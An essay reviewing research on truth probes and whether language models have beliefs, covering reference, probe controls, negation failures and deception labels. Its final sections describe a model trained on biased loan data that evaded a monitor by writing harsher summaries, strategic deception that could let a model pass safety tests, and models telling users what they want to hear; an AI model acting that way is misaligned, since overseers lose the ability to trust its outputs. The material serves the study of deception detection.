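An invented example shows what this rewards. Suppose that half of the texts containing the words "The capital of Australia is" are reference works, which always continue with "Canberra". The other half are casual posts, which continue with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. The average cost of the best possible forecast, in bits, is given by

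$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the proportion of "Canberra". A model that can't tell the two kinds of text apart does best by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, which costs $H(0.8) \approx 0.72$ bits. A model that recognises the kind of text can give 1 for reference works and 0.6 for posts, which costs $\tfrac12 \cdot 0+\tfrac12 H(0.6) \approx 0.49$ bits. Training therefore pushes the model to represent who is writing. In this example, it gains nothing more by representing where Australia's parliament sits.

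When a model is trained on a whole library, knowing where a country's capital is becomes useful, because the location affects what people write about embassies, ministers' travel and protests outside parliament. A model that represented this fact once could use it to predict text on all these subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar, more general point against critics who say that a model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that these critics infer how a system works from what it was built to achieve. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans still track the truth in some domains because it helps them do so.

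There is some evidence that models learn the layout of the world from text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) cites work by Liétard and colleagues, who used probes to predict cities' coordinates from the representations in several language models. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. This doesn't show whether the representations track where cities are or what people write about where they are, because what people write is mostly correct.

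### Whether the words reach the world at all

A more radical worry is that a text-trained model's words and states aren't about Canberra at all, so they would be neither true nor false and there would be nothing to verify. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to other entries. Lists of numbers have the same problem as symbols, since they too are related only to one another. Those relations aren't enough to give them meaning, because indefinitely many networks could be equally coherent, as in Russell's objection to the coherence theory of truth.

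Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words can get their connection to the world from other people. In their example, a student called Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing about anyone. Luke's message is about Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell a beech from an elm can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

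A speaker can refer to things she has never met, can't recognise and is wrong about. This removes one reason to deny that a model's words refer, namely that the model has never seen or tasted anything. Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to use the screen well and typed a sentence with the name "Peano" in it, most people would accept that the sentence was about Peano.

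The remaining question is whether a model belongs to a language community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they leave the question open. A speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, as a small child does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues for this requirement and cites the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that borrowing a word's reference from other speakers requires an intention to defer to them.

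Even if the defence succeeds, it gives little assurance that what a model says is true. Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him. Similarly, if a model's words refer to Canberra, the researcher can check what it says about the city, but she has no reason yet to expect it to be true.

The defence also limits what probes can show. According to the Kripkean view that Cappelen and Dever set out in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a word's reference depends on a chain of communication outside the speaker, not on how the symbol figures in a network's calculations. If internal states get their content in this way too, nobody could read all of it off the activations. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example shows why. Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ. People there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ even if nobody on either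 planet knows any chemistry. If two models had identical weights, but one was trained on our texts and the other on theirs, every probe would give the same readings for both, although their states would be about different liquids. A researcher can usually find out which planet the texts came from, but only from evidence other than the probe.

Some words may no longer refer to anything. Yudkowsky imagines a literature professor who teaches that certain authors are "post-utopians" and that the sign of this is "colonial alienation". The students learn to answer one phrase with the other. Perhaps the professor learned the terms the same way, and nobody alive means anything by them. A model trained on the students' essays might well develop a state that separates the post-utopians from everyone else. A probe could then match the professor's answer key every time by detecting how people use a phrase.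 Yudkowsky mentions a way to test whether the label tracks anything more, which is to give several professors new writing by unknown authors and see whether they independently reach the same verdicts.

### Images, tools and outcomes

Many current systems also process images, search the web and run programs, so their contact with the world isn't limited to a fixed collection of texts. Whether this helps realist replies carry over to them depends on what the new input does.

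Coelho Mollo and Millière test the value of sensory data with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings learns to predict the next few seconds. It would have far more information about the world than a network trained on text, but it would still be predicting records of other people's dealings with the world, as a language model does. They conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be about something. The theories they draw on require a causal link between the state and the thing, together with a history of learning or selection that gave the state the function of carrying information about it. The function is needed to explain error. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake, because smoke never acquired the function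 of indicating fire.

Images may help more with truth than with reference. A photograph of Parliament House doesn't depend on a writer's beliefs, although its caption does. The photograph can therefore correct some errors that writers share, at least about things a camera can capture.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. They argue that it can help give models the right causal and historical relations to the world. It's less clear that this training makes the models' states true. Raters may check an answer about Australia in an atlas, but if they don't, they pass on their own opinions instead of facts. Herrmann and Levinstein say such training partly makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. *Meaning and understanding in large language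 models* (2023) raises the question of whether models could be just as successful without any referential grounding, in which case their success would not be evidence of grounding.

Feedback from outcomes is the training signal most like a cliff, which is dangerous whatever anyone believes about it. If training includes running a program that the model has written, whether the program crashes doesn't depend on any writer's opinion. But this feedback corrects only what the test measures, so it could improve the model's beliefs about sorting algorithms without correcting a mistake about Australia.

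Tools that a model uses in conversation work differently. A thermometer reading can correct its answer about the temperature, and a web search brings in more text, which may be right or wrong. But in the standard design that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, the weights stay fixed after training and the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A researcher who probed it the next day, without the tool, could find the old error. So the causal reply may hold for only some of a model's states, depending on what corrected each of them.

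### Finding beliefs by assuming that most are true

Donald Davidson's reply to the sceptic starts from how we find out what someone believes. Suppose a traveller meets people whose language she doesn't know, and they say a certain sentence whenever it starts to rain. She could translate it as "it is raining", or as "it is dry" and conclude that they are always wrong about the weather. The second translation is perverse. According to Davidson's principle of charity, she has to assume that the speakers' beliefs are mostly true, because otherwise she can't make sense of their having beliefs at all. If the principle is right, we can rule out that most of someone's beliefs are false without comparing the whole body of them with the world.

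Similarly, reversing the sign of every weight in a linear probe turns a reading of 0.90 into 0.10, so a probe that is wrong about 95% of statements becomes right about 95%. Nothing in the geometry of the activations marks one end of the probe's direction as "true". The researcher normally chooses the end where the true statements are, which is the charitable translation. An intervention could give her a separate reason for the choice, if pushing activations towards one end made the model answer "false".

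Herrmann and Levinstein build charity into their account of what would count as a belief in a language model. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What the state represents is mostly true, on questions where the model should have true beliefs | True beliefs should help explain why the model performs well |
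| Coherence | The readings are roughly consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations such as "A and B" | Otherwise nobody could say what the model believes |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across different subjects | Researchers can then read beliefs where they don't know the answer |
| Use | The model uses the state as a belief in working out its output | Beliefs guide action |

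"Accuracy" in this list means that the state is true, not that it was read correctly. This is a strange condition to impose when the state's truth is in question. Suppose a researcher tests two directions in a model's activations on 1,000 settled statements. One matches the facts on 950 of them and the other on 600. If she counts only the first as the model's belief and then reports that 95% of its beliefs about these statements are true, that figure partly reflects how she chose the direction. The model might have been relying on the second direction. The condition of use guards against this mistake because it requires the state to influence the output in the right way as well as match the facts.

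Herrmann and Levinstein have practical reasons for requiring beliefs to be mostly accurate. They want beliefs to explain a model's success, and a state that is mostly wrong, and whose errors don't affect performance, can't explain that success. They also consider requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence. This is more attractive philosophically, because people control what a model reads and could feed it lies, like Descartes's demon. But it's hard to test, because nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.

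The realist replies also don't require accuracy on every subject. A traveller interpreting an unfamiliar language starts with remarks about rain and chairs and leaves monetary policy for later. Similarly, a test set for a model should contain settled facts that the model has had every chance to learn, and exclude questions such as whether humans have free will.

Used in this way, the condition resembles the calibration of a thermometer. Someone marks the mercury's level in melting ice and in boiling water, then uses the marks to measure the temperature of a bath. The thermometer is guaranteed to be right at the two marks, but its reading for the bath is new information. Similarly, a researcher can use settled facts to identify a state, then find out what the model represents about disputed facts, including things it gets wrong. This works only if the scale is consistent between the marks,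 which for a model is the condition of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the truth direction seemed to differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

Under the accuracy condition, therefore, any beliefs a model has about the calibrating facts must be mostly true. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the model may have no beliefs at all. The condition is least suitable for a model trained on systematic falsehoods. Such a model could have a state that functions exactly like a belief but is usually wrong, and the researcher would conclude that it wasn't a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness may be the better condition for models trained on specially selected or synthetic data. An auditor who suspects tampering can't safely assume that the model is an ordinary one.

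### What training selected a state to reflect

Other theories leave more room for error by basing a state's content on its origins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of views on which content depends on function, usually understood as what natural selection or a similar process selected something for. Abram Demski's post *Teleosemantics!* restates this idea as the claim that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately.

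This explains why a map is about a city but not the reverse. The information they share is the same in both directions, but the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city. A probe's score has the same limitation, since it measures only how well activations and labels go together. The theory also accounts for someone who is wrong about everything around her, such as Demski's example of a blindfolded person in Paris who thinks she is in London. Her detailed picture fits nothing nearby, but it is still a picture of London streets.

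Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses an account by Fred Dretske to explain how an internal state could come to represent something without a designer. Suppose an animal has a brain state that reliably occurs when fruit is hanging overhead. When the state triggers reaching, the animal eats. Over time, its brain comes to use the state to trigger reaching because the state occurs when fruit is there, and so the state comes to represent fruit. Grzankowski thinks training could do the same for a network, since it also strengthens useful states without an engineer deciding what they represent.

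It's harder to say what next-word training selects a state to reflect. A state that is active for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" may have survived training because it went with the location of the capital, or because it went with what people write about the capital. Both descriptions fit when writers are right, but when writers name Sydney, training favours whatever predicts "Sydney". If the state therefore means only that people write that Canberra is the capital, it is true as long as they write that, and it would be a mistake to check it against an atlas. A defender of the ordinary reading, on which the state is about Australia itself, can answer that its meaning depends on why it was useful. If it helped predict thousands of different sentences because they all depended on one fact about Australia, that fact is plausibly what the state represents.

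The same difficulty arises for animals. Grzankowski says that more specific experiments have led to progress in the debate over whether a toad's brain state represents flies, shadows or nutritious things. For models, the useful test cases are statements for which the candidate properties differ. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that properties such as "true and believed by most Westerners" will coincide with truth on any usable set of statements. Researchers can at least use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular belief. Separating truth from what scientists accept is much harder, because researchers will usually take their labels from scientists.

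A well-known objection to these theories concerns Swampman, an exact copy of a man that a bolt of lightning creates by chance in a swamp. He talks and acts just as the man would, but his thoughts have no history of optimisation, so on these theories they have no content. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers the reply that we could usefully treat his thoughts as if they had such a history, and objects that their content would then no longer come from the history. Trained models, unlike Swampman, do have a history of optimisation. If that history fixes content, a researcher needs the records of a model's training as well as its activations to know what the activations represent.

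### Belief and acceptance

Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, pursue propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems by attributing propositional attitudes to them, such as beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a common way to do this, in which researchers list the features of a belief, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are one such list.

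Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet these conditions without being a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes from belief. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not she believes it. For example, a treasurer may budget on the assumption that a grant won't arrive, although she thinks it probably will. The assumption guides many of her decisions and has to be consistent with the rest of her plans. If a model's states were acceptances rather than beliefs, a probe could still find them, and an intervention could still show that they affected the output.

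Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A person's beliefs should change with the evidence but not with the practical stakes alone, while what she accepts can vary with the stakes. If overspending became harmless, a treasurer might start planning to spend a grant without having learned anything new about whether it will arrive. A probe trained on isolated sentences labelled true or false has no examples of such changes to learn from. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings.

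The problem may lie more in the usual datasets than in probes. A researcher could take readings for the Canberra sentence in a quiz, a visa application and a short story, and vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede say that working out how to design a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself. Herrmann and Levinstein gave the limited behaviour of language models as a reason to look inside them, but that reason is weaker now that models run programs and carry out long tasks.

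Even a reading that changed between settings would be hard to interpret. Friedman and Duede mention the view that human belief is fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs in the same person. A changed reading might therefore mean that the model had only accepted the claim as a working assumption, that its beliefs were fragmented, or that the probe had stopped working outside its training setting. It would help to give the model strong evidence against the claim while keeping the setting and the stakes the same, since this should normally weaken a belief but might not weaken a working assumption.

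## Probes trained on labelled statements

Most truth probes are trained on statements that someone has already labelled true or false. One example is the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 and that Levinstein and Herrmann later reconstructed.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They labelled each one 1 for true or 0 for false, with roughly half in each group. They then ran the statements through OPT-6.7b, a language model from Meta, and recorded its activations. The probe was a small neural network that turned an activation into a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusted its weights to bring that number closer to the label. To test whether the probe worked beyond the subjects it was trained on, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, where it did fairly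 well.

A labeller marks "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" true or false by checking a reference table or relying on what she knows about anteaters. A program then compares the probe's readings with her labels, both in training and in testing on statements about a new subject. Neither step compares the readings directly with the facts about anteaters or with the model's internal state. A score of 90% means that the probe agrees with the labeller on about 90% of the statements, but it doesn't show whether the disagreements are the probe's mistakes or the model's.

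Azaria and Mitchell generated some of their labelled statements with ChatGPT and then curated them by hand, so part of the standard for judging one language model came from another. Levinstein and Herrmann also found the sentence "Humans have five senses" among the dataset's scientific facts, though it isn't unambiguously true. If the sentence is labelled "true" but the model represents it as false, because its training text described balance as a sense, a probe that detects this correctly will be scored as wrong.

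Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to avoid wrong labels and facts the model hadn't learned by using simple, uncontroversial statements that their models very probably understood, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". When the label is right and the model has learned the fact, a wrong reading is probably due to an error in the probe. However, the probe is then trained only on statements that the labeller and the model both judge correctly.

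### What a probe can learn by itself

High agreement with the labels might also come from the probe's own abilities. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, whether or not the model has computed any part of the task itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from an older language model called ELMo. For comparison they made up a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in English explains these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

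$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy, but the large neural network learned a random list almost as well as it learned grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

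Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but must always have the same label in the control task. The best way to do the control task is therefore to memorise the labels, which makes it rather unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This was the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe.

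The most important requirement for testing a truth probe is to use statements on new subjects. A linear probe on a model with 4,096 numbers per activation can almost always fit any labelling of 1,500 statements, even a random one, because it has more weights than there are statements. Its accuracy on the training statements is therefore no evidence that it detects truth. Fitting the label for "Bhopal is in India" doesn't help a probe classify "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'", so a high score on a new subject must come from something the subjects share, though that may not be truth.

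*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to a worry of this kind. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat their shuffled versions, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A truth researcher could use the same control for any rival property she can name, but not for one she hasn't thought of.

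### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run so many statistical tests, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to come out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did a similar experiment with a language model. They replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older model, with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on its activations could still tell positive from negative reviews better than chance.

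A random network is less dead than the salmon in one respect. Its activations still carry a good deal of information about which words went in, and a review that contains "awful" is probably negative. The probe can learn this from the labels without the network having learned anything. So instead of asking whether a probe beats guessing, Méloux and colleagues ask whether it does better on the trained network than on randomised copies of it. With $B$ random copies, the estimated p-value is

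$$\hat p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random copies that score at least as well})}{B+1}$$

They used 20 copies. If the trained network beats all of them, $\hat p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy does as well, $\hat p$ rises to about 0.095.

For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed this stricter test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names, and the final layers of a small trained model did beat the random versions. The check therefore rules out many findings, but not all. None of these experiments was about truth, but the check is relevant to truth probes too. In a well-balanced set of statements, "India" appears as often in false sentences as in true ones, so no single word predicts whether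 a statement is true. If a probe on a random network still did well, the researcher should suspect a problem with the statements.

Even if the model has learned the information, the probe's readings may not be the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what his uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's opinions.

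### What happened when researchers added "not"

The best-known failure of truth probes involved negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. They made new test sets by negating existing statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the new statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 0.5.

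| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

For the last column, they added the original scientific facts, which were the positive versions of the test sentences, to the training set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The probe still did little better than guessing.

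A probe that tracked truth would have scored about 0.82 on the negated statements, while one that ignored the word "not" would have given each the same reading as the original and scored about 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The probe scored 0.37, which matches neither. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones. They compare it to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

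Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe might detect close association between terms, such as "Beijing" and "China", instead of truth. Such a probe would be right about "The city of Beijing is in China" and wrong about "The city of Beijing is not in China". A probe that detected probable text could make a similar mistake, because France is the country a model gives the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

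### Truth directions that survive the test

To address these failures, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that relying on a feature like close association would help a probe on one half of the data and hurt it on the other. They used three sizes of LLaMA-2, another family of Meta models, and tested each probe on subjects and sentence forms that weren't in its training data.

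In the two larger models, truth probes trained only on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" scored above 95% on whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly. The two kinds of statement have little in common except that they can be true or false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, using sentences that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones where likely statements tended to be false, as with the negated ones. The truth probes must therefore have been using more than the plausibility of the text.

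They then tested whether the directions did anything. They showed the model a Spanish translation, followed by "This statement is:", and measured how much more probability it gave to "TRUE" than to "FALSE". Next, they added the probe's direction to the activations for false statements and measured again. If $PD^-$ and $PD^+$ are the average differences for false and true statements, and $PD^-_*$ is the average for false statements after the intervention, the effect is

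$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Suppose the model starts at −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention moves the false ones to 0.56. The effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones. The table gives some results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Training statements | How the direction was found | False made true | True made false |
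|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Researchers usually fit a linear probe with logistic regression, but they can also subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. On the Spanish statements, the two kinds of truth probe were about equally accurate, but intervening along one direction changed the model's answers far more than intervening along the other. The intervention therefore showed, at least roughly, which direction the model was using, which agreement with the labels had not revealed.

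In the last row, the direction for likely text classified truth poorly in general, but pushing along it changed the answers nearly as much as pushing along some truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because probable Spanish translations are nearly always true (the correlation is 0.95), but they list it as unexplained. The result weakens the case for inferring that a direction represents truth from its effect on whether the model answers TRUE.

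Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why "not" caused so much trouble. In the models they examined, true and false statements separate along two directions. A general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for every statement. A second direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones, so that the false ones lie further along it. They approximate each activation as

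$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

It follows that changing an affirmative statement from false to true moves the activation by $2(t_G + t_P)$, while the same change in a negated statement moves it by $2(t_G - t_P)$. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements will learn to measure along $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements it then registers a change of

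$$2(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

This is zero if the two directions are equally long, and the probe then does no better than chance. It is negative if $t_P$ is longer, and the probe then tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. That would fit the scores of 0.37, although Levinstein and Herrmann used a different model and a nonlinear probe.

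Training on both kinds of statement allows a researcher to separate $t_G$ from $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues' probe, trained this way, scored 93.9% on topics it hadn't seen. It also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations, where its accuracy fell by only a few percentage points. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture did just as well on new topics, scoring 94.6%, so most of the improvement on Azaria and Mitchell's approach probably comes from better training data. Other features that correlate with truth remain. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. It didn't carry over to other topics, which is consistent with it having learned a feature specific to the city statements.

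### Readings that change with the context

All these experiments give the model one statement at a time. In real use, a statement comes after other text, and it's less clear what the probe should report. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before each statement. For example, "In New York, days are shortest in December" might follow the premise that December does not fall in New York's winter. The model could ignore the premise and rely on what it learned in training, accept the premise as a reader accepts the premises of a story, or assess whether the premise is true before judging the statement. Checking the facts about New York doesn't settle which of these the probe ought to report.

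On all of these views, some premises should not change the probe's reading, such as one about an unrelated subject or one made of random letters. Schouten and colleagues measure the error as the change in the reading after such a premise, divided by the change after a relevant one. If the reading is 0.6 for a statement on its own, 0.9 after a relevant premise and 0.75 after random letters, the changes are 0.3 and 0.15, so the error is 0.5.

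The tests covered models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from two families. The probes generally responded to context, as they should, but contexts that should have been irrelevant often changed the readings too. The kind of error depended on the model, layer and dataset. A probe that has passed every test on isolated sentences may therefore give a different reading for the Canberra sentence in the middle of a conversation, and the researcher can't assume from this that the model's belief has changed.

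Their intervention results were more favourable to truth directions. When they moved the activation for a premise along the direction, the results suggested that the reading for the following statement depended on the premise's position along it. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction to draw conclusions, and not only to choose between the words "TRUE" and "FALSE".

### True, or believed by experts

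Better training data can rule out close association, probability and many other features as what a probe detects, but it can't rule out a property that coincides with truth on every statement the researcher can label. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish truth from common belief in their experiments, because they used only uncontroversial statements.

Suppose a researcher has 100 statements about chess endings, each saying that White can force a win from some position. She labels them using a handbook by grandmasters, who are right about 98 of the positions. They call position A a draw when it's a win, and position B a win when it's a draw. She finds a direction in a model's activations and wonders whether it represents "true" or "believed by experts".

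| Statements | Handbook label | Reading if the state is "true" | Reading if the state is "believed by experts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 undisputed positions | correct | same as the label | same as the label |
| "White wins from A" | false | true | false |
| "White wins from B" | true | false | true |
| Agreement with the handbook | | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Assume the probe reads either kind of state correctly 95% of the time. For an undisputed position, both hypotheses predict the same reading with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and 98 such positions give a ratio of $1^{98} = 1$. Ten thousand more would not change it, just as Roxanne could learn nothing about her gauge from further readings. For A or B, the hypotheses predict opposite readings, and the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the readings for A and B both match the truth, they favour "true" by $19^2 = 361$ to 1,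 and if both match the handbook, they favour "believed by experts" by the same ratio.

To use this evidence, the researcher has to know that A and B are the positions where the experts are wrong, and she can't learn that from the handbook. If she scores the probe against the handbook, a perfect reading of a state that tracks truth scores slightly lower than a perfect reading of a state that tracks opinion. If she trains on all 100 statements, the two wrong labels push the probe towards opinion. In chess, a computer can settle who wins from a position with few pieces by searching every line of play. This gives her a label that doesn't depend on what grandmasters think, but few subjects have a comparable method.

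Positions A and B can separate the hypotheses only if the model can judge those positions better than its labellers can. If it has only read chess books and can't calculate, it can't tell that the grandmasters are wrong about A, so a state that tracked truth as well as the model could would give the same reading as one that tracked opinion.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this problem central to their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and a second system, the reporter, that learns to answer questions about what the AI knows. People train the reporter on cases where they can check the answers themselves. A good reporter would translate the AI's knowledge into words. A reporter they call a human simulator would work out what a person watching the cameras would believe and say that, and it would do equally well in training.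 The two would give different answers if somebody stole the diamond and left the cameras showing a picture of it, which is the case the owners wanted a reporter for.

The simplicity of a linear truth probe gives some protection against its learning to report what the labeller believes instead of what is true. The probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can't work out for itself what a person would believe. It could learn to report the labeller's opinion only if the model already represented such opinions. A language model may well do so, because representing what people think helps it predict what they write.

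### Labels for deception

A labeller can check whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true using sources other than the model. A deception probe needs labels that record whether the model was lying. If a model says that a house has no termites, an inspector can find out whether this is true, but whether the model was lying depends on what it believed and what it was trying to do.

Bürger and colleagues tested their truth probe on lies told in role-play. They gave LLaMA3-8B 26 scenarios, each in one version with a reason to lie and one without. In one scenario, the model played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with a hidden termite problem. The first author sorted the 208 replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The probe classified these with 93.8% accuracy, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression, although both had been trained only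 on simple factual statements. The other 104 replies were ambiguous or fitted neither category, so these accuracies apply only to replies that a person found easy to classify.

It's also debatable whether the estate agent was lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that playing a deceptive character counts as deception, since the model may only be following an instruction to write fiction. They are interested in strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Such deception might let a dangerous model pass its safety tests. They argue that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples needed to tell whether a detector catches it.

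Behaviour can mislead without any intention behind it. A stick insect's body deceives birds, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe, and would play differently if she thought the bluff would fail.

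The same question arises with trained models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications on biased data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities more critically instead, and the monitor missed the bias. The model might have planned this concealment, or it might have acquired a reflex, like the opossum's, to write harsher summaries for some people. The summaries would read the same either way, so a labeller who saw only the summaries couldn't say whether a deception detector should fire.

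A prompt can change what a model believes as well as give it a reason to lie. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, a researcher may label this a lie when the model is honestly reporting a belief it got from the prompt. Schouten and colleagues' results suggest this is a real possibility, since their truth readings changed with the preceding text.

To label a reply as deceptive, researchers thus already need to know the model's beliefs and aims, which the probe was supposed to reveal. This is closer to Roxanne's mistake than anything in the training of truth probes, but it isn't quite the same, because behaviour can supply independent evidence. The dog's owner can look sceptical and see whether it stops whining. Researchers can test a model far more thoroughly by changing what it has reason to believe about its audience, running it again and seeing whether its reply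 changes. Smith and colleagues recommend such experiments but warn that each one is a substantial investigation. A dataset with thousands of labelled lies would need a great many of them.

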